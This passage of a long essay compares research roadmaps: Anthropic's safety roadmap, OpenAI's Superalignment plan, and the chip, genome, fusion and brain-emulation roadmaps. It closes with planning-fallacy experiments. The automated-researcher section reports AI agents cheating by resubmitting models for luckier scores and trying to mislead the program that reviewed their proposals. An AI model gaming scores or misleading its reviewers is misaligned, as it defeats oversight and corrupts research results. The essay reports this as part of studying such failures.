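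Anthropic called the goal "retired" rather than missed. Dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable if the check could have found something. The shortfall in testing is harder to excuse because Anthropic gives no reason for it. Its policy is not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but outsiders can't tell whether it followed that policy here.

Anthropic had already changed the goal once. It first promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it said the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new text. It logged this as a clarification, but the 90 days can now start later. Since October, the alignment part of the roadmap has had no goal with a target date, while Anthropic reconsiders which goals would help most.

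### Who decides whether a goal was met

Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. Its policy requires it to discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The unredacted roadmap is open to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, so they could notice if a public claim was false.

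Williams and Freund call this arrangement grading one's own homework. They still think the roadmap is valuable, because concrete near-term goals let outsiders judge how realistic Anthropic's plans are. They also prefer openly non-binding goals to promises that a company won't keep. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could trigger very costly protections or a pause. The main consequence of missing a roadmap goal is embarrassment, so Anthropic has less reason to hide the truth.

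In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the new policy binds Anthropic, so readers have to trust the company. He also thinks the planned measures miss the main danger of automated AI research, which is that AI may become far more capable very quickly. If he is right, Anthropic could meet all its dated goals and still be unprepared for that danger.

Keeping the old wording of each goal in the roadmap helps with part of the trust problem, because anyone can compare the versions and see changes such as the one to the 90 days. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The web page listing changes to the policy did not highlight this one, though a linked document discussed it. Even with the roadmap, outsiders can't check work that Anthropic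 keeps private. Williams and Freund suggest that it also commit to a minimum level of staffing or funding for its goals, which would at least show how hard it was trying.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year. He didn't list the problems or say how often a method must detect one to count as reliable.

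In the same essay, he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). That outcome is similar to the 2027 goal, so he seems to have meant 2027 as a target and the later dates as his forecast. He wanted to move faster because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

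The roadmap's goals don't include the 2027 aim of detecting most problems. The closest equivalent was part of the retired goal, which included using interpretability to add meaningful information to what behavioural tests reveal. That is much easier than detecting most problems, yet in February 2026 Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic also warned that there might not be enough time to apply interpretability to a new model before its release.

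By October, Anthropic considered interpretability an important part of its alignment assessments. This shows that the methods are useful enough for regular work, but not what share of problems they detect. In the auditing game, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded only 12–15% of the time. That test covered one model and one kind of problem, and human investigators with more tools might do better. Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned toward more immediate safety work, which could help with detection or take people away from the methods needed to meet the goal.

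A larger auditing game could test the aim, but only if someone decided beforehand what detection rate counts as reliable and how many false alarms are acceptable. Otherwise, when the date comes, Anthropic could reasonably argue either that it had met the aim or that it had not.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the date of the announcement, spread over the four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company acquired more computing power. The announcement gave outsiders no way to check that the team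 received it.

The first step was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to help align more capable systems. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the intended researcher as trustworthy as well as human-level. To align it, the team planned to

- train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its work
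- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that its methods caught the worst cases.

In a footnote, OpenAI said that success required evidence that convinced researchers in machine learning and safety. The team therefore could not decide by itself that it had succeeded, whereas Anthropic can do so with its roadmap. But OpenAI didn't say which researchers it had to convince or how to measure their agreement.

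OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a four-year plan and in the same month that both of the team's leaders left. The plan's deadline, July 2027, is still ahead. The team's end is very weak evidence about whether the technical plan could have worked.

### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic reported progress on something resembling OpenAI's first step. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured).

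Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tackled each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, using

share of the gap closed = (score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score),

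where 1 is a perfect score. It combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy, with the other seven problems in between. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

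Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. On all seven problems that people had tried, the agents' best methods beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison.

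In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten problems.

### How much of OpenAI's first step this is

On problems that people can already measure, the agents did much of what the automated researcher was meant to do. They found methods, ran the experiments and improved on their earlier attempts. Giving them a human idea to start from didn't help. People still chose the problems and built the benchmarks, and the agents would have no benchmark to work against for an unfamiliar kind of misalignment. The other version of the paper has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment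 Failures*.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had earlier tried agents on a problem closer to OpenAI's main worry, how people can supervise AI smarter than themselves. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. On a scale where 0 is the weak model's performance and 1 is that of a strong model trained on correct answers, two of the researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a commercial Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

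There has been less progress on making the automated researcher trustworthy. Chen's team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. Some agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Hidden test data and monitoring kept cheating out of the reported results, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. OpenAI's plan required an automated researcher that people could trust on work that was harder to check.

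This progress came from a different company, which shows that work on a step in a plan can continue after the team assigned to it closes. A roadmap naming that team would then be out of date, but a capability tree would still be accurate. The plan may also have influenced the later work, since Leike co-authored the earlier Anthropic study and Chen and colleagues cite the OpenAI announcement in their first sentence. But automating research was an obvious use for better AI agents, and others might well have tried it anyway.

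### Different kinds of goals

The three main cases differ in more than whether they had a measure:

| Goal | Time allowed | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teaming | 10 months | comparison with the bug bounty | done early, by Anthropic's own judgement |
| Amodei's interpretability aim | 20 to 32 months | none specified | not yet due, and hard to score |
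| OpenAI's Superalignment plan | 48 months | experts must be convinced | team disbanded after 10 months |

The red-teaming goal had a measure, which made it easier to judge and probably easier to work toward, because the team could tell how far it had to go. But the task was also much smaller, and the team already had a technical approach in mind. A precise measure would not have made superintelligence alignment achievable in ten months. Longer plans also give staff more time to leave and companies more time to change priorities, even if the research is going well.

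These cases come from only two companies, and nearly all the completed goals come from one roadmap that is less than a year old. Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve, so its record can't be used to estimate how often safety goals in general succeed. The record is also limited evidence about the company's confidence ratings. Anthropic finished both goals it rated high confidence throughout on time or within a day, but they amounted to writing a report and starting some projects. It had moderate confidence in at least part of two other goals, and it finished one early and retired the other.

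## Roadmaps in other sciences and what became of them

Anthropic's safety roadmap is too new to show how roadmaps turn out in the long run, but other fields have much older ones. Chip companies shared a roadmap for more than twenty years, and fusion researchers are still working toward a reactor that US planners in 1976 thought they could finish by 1990 with enough money.

### Roadmapping as a practice

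Engineers drew roadmaps long before anyone wrote about the method. Kerr and Phaal's *Technology roadmapping* reproduces a 1963 NASA chart that arranges space missions from uncrewed flights near Earth to crewed flights to the planets. The chart has no dates, but the lecture that went with it put a lunar base in the second half of the 1970s, and nobody has built one yet.

The first journal article on roadmaps came from Motorola in 1987. Each division compiled an eight-part document that included a technology forecast, a budget of money and engineers, and a chart that lined up future products with the technologies they needed. The published example covered car radios and extended ten years ahead.

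The eighth part was a minority report. It described a promising product or process that lacked general agreement or a persuasive advocate, so that senior managers would still hear about it. This was sensible because most roadmaps come from workshops where people talk until they agree, and a group can agree on something false. Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, cites Motorola's rule as an example of how to challenge consensus in a healthy planning process. Hubinger's tree had no minority report, although commenters in effect wrote one by proposing different prerequisites.

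Phaal's *An Introductory Guide to Strategic and Technology Roadmaps* argues that people should judge a roadmap by whether it gave an organisation confidence in its decisions and agreement about them, not by its accuracy as a forecast. That test may be enough for a company that revises its roadmap every year, but a roadmap can pass it even when the decisions are wrong.

Marblestone wrote his 2025 guide for scientists instead of product managers. He looks for bottlenecks that hold back a whole field and are too big for one laboratory or grant. In his view, a goal is worth a roadmap when experts agree it would matter enormously but disagree about whether anyone can reach it soon. The goal also has to be precise enough for people to do calculations about it, such as mapping every connection in a mouse's brain for a large but reasonable sum. A goal as broad as "working on Alzheimer's" pulls a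 workshop in too many directions.

Marblestone would invite experts who feel held back by how their field works, along with some newcomers. Unlike Motorola's planners, he does not aim for consensus, and he accepts that the document may contain routes that no single participant believes in. He cites as a success a 2018 paper by Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov on how to measure the proteins in single cells far more sensitively. It led to the founding of a research organisation to do the work. Marblestone's own organisation looks for projects of this kind, so he has a reason to choose encouraging examples.

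### The semiconductor roadmaps

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns let it fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, onto each chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors was doubling every year. He later revised the period to two years, and people now call the trend Moore's law.

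Each generation of chips requires new lenses, masks, chemicals and measuring instruments, often from different suppliers. A chipmaker can't start production until all of them are ready, so a supplier that finishes three years early has to wait for the others. This gave competing companies a good reason to agree on dates.

The US semiconductor industry held its first large planning workshop with government agencies in 1991, when Japanese companies were ahead. According to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), the Semiconductor Industry Association took over in 1992, with Gordon Moore as chair. About 200 people met for three days and set requirements for the next 15 years, with a new chip generation every three years. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allowing 35% for lithography (the printing step) and 20% for cleaning. Industry associations from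 Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined, and the first international edition came out in 1999.

There is good evidence that this roadmap changed what people worked on. The 1992 participants concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing. The next year, the board of SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers, ordered new work in those three areas. SEMATECH then organised its programmes around the roadmap's categories, and the US government used the roadmap to help set its funding priorities.

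Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, also found that the roadmap had a drawback. It drew university researchers toward the industry's most pressing short-term problems while companies were closing or shrinking the laboratories that had done long-term research.

### Which chip targets the industry met

The industry's record depends very much on which target one checks:

| Target | Edition | Planned date | What happened |
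|---|---|---|---|
| features 0.18 micrometres wide | 1994 | 2001 | 1999 |
| memory chips that hold 4 gigabits | 1994 | 2004 | about 2010 |
| processors that run at 53.2 GHz | 2003 | 2018 | about 5 GHz in 2018 |
| production on 450 mm wafers | 2009 | 2014–16 | development stalled |
| extreme ultraviolet lithography | 2009 | an option for 2013 | mass production in 2019 |

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, and the industry did best on the sizes that determine that number. Khan reports that transistor gates shrank faster than planners projected in any of the editions he checked. Chip area and clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) levelled off much earlier than planned.

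The clock speed forecast failed almost at once. Planners expected an increase of about 21% a year from 2003 to 2018, but in mid-2004 Intel cancelled its planned single-core desktop chips and began moving to chips with several slower processors. The problem was heat. The power a switching transistor uses is roughly

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its width. *C* and *V* both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and *f* can rise by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor then falls by about half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gets no hotter. But if *V* can't fall any further, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

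In a section of the 1994 edition called "Needs Not Addressed", some of the planners warned that voltage could not keep falling and encouraged research on new kinds of device. The 1997 edition barely mentions the subject. The industry had identified a missing prerequisite but left it out of the main plan, perhaps because nobody knew how to schedule it.

The 450 mm wafers failed for economic reasons. They have 2.25 times the area of the 300 mm wafers now in use, so each would yield more chips. The plan in *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) was for pilot lines in 2012 and production two to four years later. SemiWiki, a trade blog, later reported talk at a conference that Intel had taken its staff and money off the project because its existing factories weren't busy enough, and that the new date was 2023. The consortium developing the wafers stalled after Intel and Samsung left.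 Chips kept improving on 300 mm wafers, so the larger size was not a prerequisite, though it would have helped.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, a fourteenth of the wavelength factories used before. It was late mainly because engineers struggled to build a bright enough light source. Neisser and Wurm (2012), in *ITRS lithography roadmap*, thought the first production machines, due in 2013, would probably be bright enough for pilot production. SemiWiki describes a slide from the chipmaker TSMC showing about ten years of brightness forecasts from the machines' manufacturer, each of which predicted a huge increase.

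### Steps that turned out to be unnecessary

Planners were often wrong about what had to come next in lithography. In 1987 they listed X-rays as an option for features of 0.35 micrometres, and many in the industry believed ordinary optical methods were close to their limits. Engineers ended up making those features with an existing kind of ultraviolet light.

The same thing happened again in the early 2000s. Factories were using light of 193 nanometres and the industry had started work on 157. The smallest half pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in one exposure is

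0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA,

where NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. NA can't exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. This is 1 for air, so the limit is 48 nanometres with the old light and 39 with the new. Engineers then put water, with an index of 1.44, under the lens. The old light could now reach 34 nanometres, so the industry dropped the 157-nanometre step, along with the new lens glass and chemicals it would have required.

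Chipmakers got below 34 nanometres by printing a layer in several stages, a slow and expensive method called multiple patterning. TSMC used it to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and added EUV the following year. So even EUV was not strictly necessary to reach that generation, though all the leading manufacturers have since adopted it.

None of these mistakes did much harm to the plan, because the planners mainly targeted pattern size rather than method. The 2009 edition listed several possible methods for each size, with dates by which the industry had to choose. Like a capability tree, this is a good way to handle uncertain prerequisites.

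The roadmap helped suppliers time improvements such as better lenses, but the industry did much worse when it needed a completely new invention. In the 2001 edition, planners expected progress with the existing kind of silicon transistor to end by 2016, and added a chapter on possible replacements. None of the five main candidates that Khan lists for 2001 was still in the chapter ten years later. In 2005 US companies started a programme to demonstrate a replacement by about 2020, with roughly $20 million a year from public and private sources. Chips still use silicon transistors, though engineers have changed their materials and shape.

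### Why the international roadmap ended

The companies that paid for the roadmap had less and less reason to share one. In 2001, 29 companies made chips with the most advanced methods, but by 2015 only 8 did, because new factories had become so expensive. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, three of the largest, bought stakes in the leading EUV manufacturer in 2012 so they could deal with it directly. Phone makers, search companies and AI researchers also began to want different specialised chips, and no single list of requirements fitted them all.

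The 2015 edition was the last. MIT Technology Review reported that the roadmap's contributors expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021, because further reductions would no longer be economical. Manufacturers have continued to fit more transistors onto chips since then. A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, also covers the applications and systems that use chips.

### Whether the roadmap made itself true

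Many people call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* describes it as an expectation that engineers and companies worked to keep true, partly for fear of falling behind. The argument seems even stronger for the roadmap. If a lens maker, a mask maker and a chemical company all expect a new generation in 2001, they will all prepare for it, and their preparation can make it arrive on time.

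Some of this probably happened, but the industry was often early, which simple coordination doesn't explain. Contributors to the ITRS, the international roadmap, found that new generations were coming at least a year sooner than the 1997 edition had projected. Neisser and Wurm write that the industry typically beat the roadmap's targets, even though many looked impossible. Companies that know their competitors' dates have a reason to aim for earlier ones.

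The rise in transistor counts was also about 25 years old by the 1991 workshop, and the early editions of the roadmap mostly extended it. Much of the roadmap's apparent predictive success therefore came from a trend that might have continued without it.

The missed targets are better evidence against the strong version of the argument, that companies meet a roadmap's targets because they believe in them. The same companies published dates for 450 mm wafers, but the wafers were not worth buying. Chips also never reached the forecast speed of 53.2 GHz, because they would have run too hot. The roadmap probably helped suppliers prepare at the same time for changes that were physically possible and profitable. How much time this saved is unknown, because no comparable industry worked without a roadmap.

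### The Human Genome Project

Marblestone traces the Human Genome Project to a series of meetings in the 1980s at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory in New York. The project aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters, or bases. The US government started it in 1990 with a budget of roughly $3 billion over 15 years and a five-year plan containing many numerical targets. The project's leaders replaced the plan in 1993, because mapping was going faster than expected, and again in 1998, when they moved the planned finish from 2005 to 2003. They announced completion in April 2003.

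| Goal | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers in 1994 |
| physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks in 1998 |
| speed of sequencing | 500 million bases a year | over 1.4 billion a year in 2002 |
| cost of sequencing | 25 cents a base | under 9 cents in 2002 |
| finished sequence | 95% of the part that contains genes | 99% in 2003 |

The last target was easier than it sounds because it left out stretches of highly repetitive DNA that the methods of the time couldn't read. About 8% of the genome remained unfinished until 2022. But because the leaders had defined the target in advance, outsiders could see that the project had met it and what it excluded.

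Cheaper sequencing was a prerequisite for finishing within the budget. In 1990, reading a base cost several dollars, so reading three billion would have cost far more than the entire project. At 9 cents a base, it would cost $270 million. The improvement came mostly from automating a method that Frederick Sanger had developed in 1977, so no fundamentally new way of reading DNA was necessary.

The planners also believed they had to map the genome before sequencing it. A map shows where each fragment belongs, which matters because many stretches of human DNA look almost the same. But in 1995 another team sequenced a whole bacterium without a map. They broke its DNA into random pieces, read them, and had a computer put them together by matching the overlaps. In 1998 Craig Venter's company Celera set out to sequence the human genome the same way and finish before the public project. Celera and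 the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000.

Celera also used the public project's data, so its result was not a clean test of whether the map was a prerequisite. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera's result depended on that data, but Celera's scientists disagreed. Researchers later sequenced many other animals mainly by Celera's method, which suggests that the map was helpful but not strictly required. Competition from Celera also makes it hard to credit the plan alone for the early finish.

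### Fusion power

Fusion reactors would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, which happens only in an extremely hot gas called a plasma. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for reactors that hold the plasma in place with magnets. It had five schedules for a demonstration power plant, one for each level of funding:

| Funding | Demonstration plant |
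|---|---|
| steady | possibly never |
| moderate growth | 2005 |
| aggressive | 1998 |
| accelerated | 1993 |
| as much as researchers could use | 1990 |

Congress passed a law in 1980 that aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000, but it didn't provide the money. Spending soon fell, and for most of the following decades inflation-adjusted spending was below even the lowest path. In 1986 the government closed a $372 million machine in California right after workers finished building it, without running any experiments.

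There is still no demonstration plant, as one would expect from the plan's first row. Nobody tried the other four rows, so the lack of a plant doesn't prove that only money was missing, although supporters of fusion often cite it as proof.

One part of the plan did receive funding, and the result was mixed. Researchers at Princeton designed a large reactor to produce as much fusion power as they put in as heat. In 1994 it reached 10.7 million watts of fusion power from about 40 million watts of heating. Plasma lost heat faster than physicists had hoped, so even with larger budgets, researchers might have had several more disappointing results before they built a working plant.

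The 1976 plan's list of technologies was also incomplete. Several private companies now rely on superconductors that work at higher temperatures and allow much stronger magnets. Physicists discovered these materials in 1986, so the plan could not have included them.

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy published a roadmap that aims to put commercial fusion power on the electricity grid by the mid-2030s. It identifies gaps in materials, fuel supply and engineering, lists actions for the next two to ten years, and relies on private companies to build the plants. But the department does not commit to any particular funding. The 1976 plan was more informative in this respect, because readers could tell from the budget which date had become unrealistic.

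### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008, after a workshop in Oxford. They divided the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

They didn't set a date for the first emulation, but they did estimate when the necessary computers would be affordable. This depended on how much detail an emulation needs:

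| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year when a $1 million computer could manage it |
|---|---|---|
| when each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| chemical activity as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

The first date has passed, and the forecast was too optimistic. In 2022, Frontier became the first computer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, and it cost about $600 million. The forecast was too optimistic even allowing for chips that do less precise arithmetic, which are much cheaper and may be good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom had extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing, just as the chip planners had extrapolated the rise in clock speed.

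The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* compares the field with the 2008 roadmap. Scanning has improved a great deal since 2008, when the only animal with a complete wiring diagram was a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 researchers published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons, and a year later others mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly.

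The worm is the best test of the roadmap's prerequisites, and it shows that a wiring diagram is not enough, though one may well be necessary. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but decades later they still had no simulation that reproduced its full behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often didn't spread as expected from the diagram, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that bypass the wiring.

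The 2025 report treats recording the activity of living brains as one of three core capabilities, alongside mapping their structure and simulating them. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought that the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for large scanning facilities. They knew they might be missing some biology, but it is hard to schedule work on a gap that nobody has identified yet.

### Artificial intelligence

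In 2019 Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the writing of *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. It came out of three workshops, one for each of its main subjects:

- combining separate abilities, such as reasoning and memory, into one system
- making AI communicate and work with people
- building systems that learn from few examples and know their own limits.

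The contributors expected each subject to need long research programmes, and wanted shared collections of knowledge that AI systems could draw on.

Less than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT followed in 2022. Developers made much of this progress by training larger networks of a similar kind on more text. They did not first have to build separate modules for different abilities or assemble a collection of common-sense facts, though both had looked like prerequisites for broad conversation.

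The third subject has held up better. Language models still make confident mistakes, and they can learn from a few examples only after training on an enormous amount of text. The roadmap was also right that universities lacked the computing power and data that companies had, and it recommended public facilities to close the gap. The National Science Foundation began funding AI institutes in 2020 and a shared national computing resource in 2024. Both resemble the recommendations, but the foundation was already preparing the institutes when the roadmap appeared, so the roadmap may have had little influence on them.

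The failure fits Marblestone's warning that intelligence has no "physics" yet. The workshop participants were experts, and OpenAI had announced GPT-2, one of the first signs of the change, six months before the roadmap came out. But experts in a field with no settled theory can easily disagree about which results matter, and a document that has to represent a whole community tends to give each research tradition its own section.

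### Comparing the five

| | Shared measure of progress | Science at the start | Who had to act together | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | size, cost and number of transistors | mostly known | many companies and suppliers | every year or two |
| Human genome | bases read, accuracy, cost | known | a few public funders | 1993 and 1998 |
| Fusion | power out compared with heat put in | partly known | one government | irregular |
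| Brain emulation | none for a whole brain | mostly unknown | nobody in charge | a review after 17 years |
| AI | none for most goals | mostly unknown | universities and public agencies | none |

The two most successful roadmaps had a clear measure of progress and relied on science that researchers largely understood. The two tend to go together, because it's much easier to agree on a measure once researchers know what a solution looks like. A good measure is not enough on its own, since fusion had one from the beginning and still has no power plant.

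Having one main funder helped the genome project, because its leaders could move money when they changed a goal, but it left fusion research vulnerable to changes in a single budget. No single authority directed the chip companies, but suppliers had to be ready at the same time, so a company that ignored the roadmap could lose sales.

Regular revision let the chip planners drop the 157-nanometre step and add new methods. Revision also makes a roadmap look more accurate than it was, because each edition replaces the old dates. Someone who read only the last edition before each event would find few serious misses. Judging a roadmap's foresight requires editions published ten or fifteen years before the event.

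Alignment research has some of the features that make roadmaps useful. Anthropic keeps a record of the old wording when it revises its safety roadmap, and people can agree on measures for particular problems, such as finding jailbreaks. A few companies also control most of the resources, so coordinating them should be easier than coordinating the whole chip industry. But nobody has a measure for alignment as a whole, or knows what a full solution would contain. In these respects it is closer to brain emulation, or to AI in 2019, than to chips or the genome. Researchers can also ignore a published tree without consequence, whereas a lens maker that ignored the chip roadmap might have had no customers.

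Another difference is that chipmakers could keep using multiple patterning, at extra cost, when EUV was late. Alignment researchers need their results before somebody builds AI that would be dangerous without them, and they mostly don't control when that happens. This makes fusion's conditional dates worth copying. An alignment team could publish one date for its present staff and computing power and another for double those resources. If it then missed its goal, others could at least tell whether it had received the resources it asked for.

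All these comparisons come from a very selective sample. Phaal mentions a survey that found more than 2,000 public roadmaps, and most company roadmaps are confidential. People remember the chip and genome roadmaps because those fields succeeded, and the 1976 fusion plan because its supporters still use it to argue for funding. The thousands of forgotten roadmaps may include many that had a clear measure, well-understood science and regular revisions, and still changed nothing. A fairer test would be to choose a few hundred roadmaps at random, write down their targets before looking up the results, and compare each roadmap's field with a similar one that had no roadmap.

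## Experiments and forecasting studies on how people plan

Nobody has compared a random sample of fields with and without roadmaps, but psychologists have run smaller experiments that randomly assigned people to different kinds of plans. Most participants made estimates about car trouble, essays or shopping, so the results don't apply directly to research. Other evidence comes from checking old forecasts and tracing inventions back to earlier work.

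### What people miss in an incomplete tree

A fault tree starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures to start would come from each branch they could see:

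| Branch | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| battery | 26 | 43 | removed |
| starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| other engine problems | 8 | 12 | removed |
| vandalism | 5 | removed | 7 |
| all other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| what "all other problems" should have been | | 47 | 61 |

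A cause makes cars fail just as often when its branch is left off the diagram, so people who saw a shortened tree should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". They added only a small part of it and attributed the rest to the causes still shown, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. When three branches were missing, they raised their estimate for "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. No experiment has tested alignment researchers, but they may be at least as likely to overlook missing branches, because the mechanics had seen many cars that wouldn't start, while nobody has seen a superhuman AI turn out to be misaligned.

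Later researchers disagreed about the explanation. One possibility is that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. Another is that the categories are ambiguous, so somebody who sees no branch for the starting system might think of a loose starter cable but count it as a battery problem. Participants might also have trusted the researchers to leave out only unimportant causes.

Russo and Kolzow tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They varied how believable the story behind the tree was, asked people to come up with causes themselves, and separately asked people to sort causes into categories. People had clear ideas about what made a tree credible, but credibility explained none of the error. The error arose mainly because the missing causes didn't come to mind, and ambiguous categories made it worse.

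Both problems can affect a dependency tree. Hubinger, a careful expert, listed only scale as an obstacle to explaining a model's parts, and many of his colleagues soon added superposition. Jeff Kaufman lowered his estimate for "something else goes wrong" after discussing his list. These experiments make that decision look riskier too, because people who discuss the same list can all overlook the same thing.

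Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch was more important when it was presented as two branches. Someone using the Foresight Institute's map to choose what to fund could likewise favour a goal just because the map's makers had divided it into more capabilities. Redrawing the tree with different divisions would be an easy way to check for this.

### Why people expect to finish early

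The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when one knows that similar tasks have taken longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied it in several groups of students. In one study, 37 students who were finishing their final-year theses estimated when they would submit them:

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
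| if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| best guess | 33.9 |
| if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. On average they took longer than their worst-case estimates, so asking planners for a pessimistic estimate doesn't solve the problem. The PERT formula gives 35 days for the students' average estimates, hardly more than their best guess.

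The researchers had other students think aloud while they made predictions. The students talked mostly about how they planned to do the work and rarely mentioned how long similar work had taken them. In another experiment, some students had to recall when they usually finished assignments and describe how the current one could follow the same pattern. On average, their predictions were no longer too optimistic. Recalling past assignments without connecting them to the current one helped much less, because students explained earlier delays as one-off bad luck.

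A research team could do something similar with its own record: before setting a date, it would look up how late its last ten projects were and explain why the next one should be different. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, recommends this "outside view", asking how long broadly similar projects took and ignoring what is special about the current one. He warns that it won't work for something as large and unusual as Denver's airport. In alignment, it should work for building an evaluation or training a sparse autoencoder, which teams have done many times, but it can't provide a date for checking a whole model for deception, because nobody has completed that task.

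Observers in the 1994 study tended to overestimate how long other people's tasks would take. A team that wants realistic dates could therefore ask both its own members and outsiders, and treat the two sets of dates as a rough range.

People can also finish late for reasons other than misjudging the amount of work. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008), a set of slides for a talk, separates mistaken beliefs from badly distributed effort, such as leaving most of a task until the end. A student may correctly estimate that an essay will take 30 hours and still miss the deadline. The same can happen to research teams whose staff have other duties, so a roadmap is more informative if it includes planned hours or staff as well as the date.

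### Breaking a task into parts

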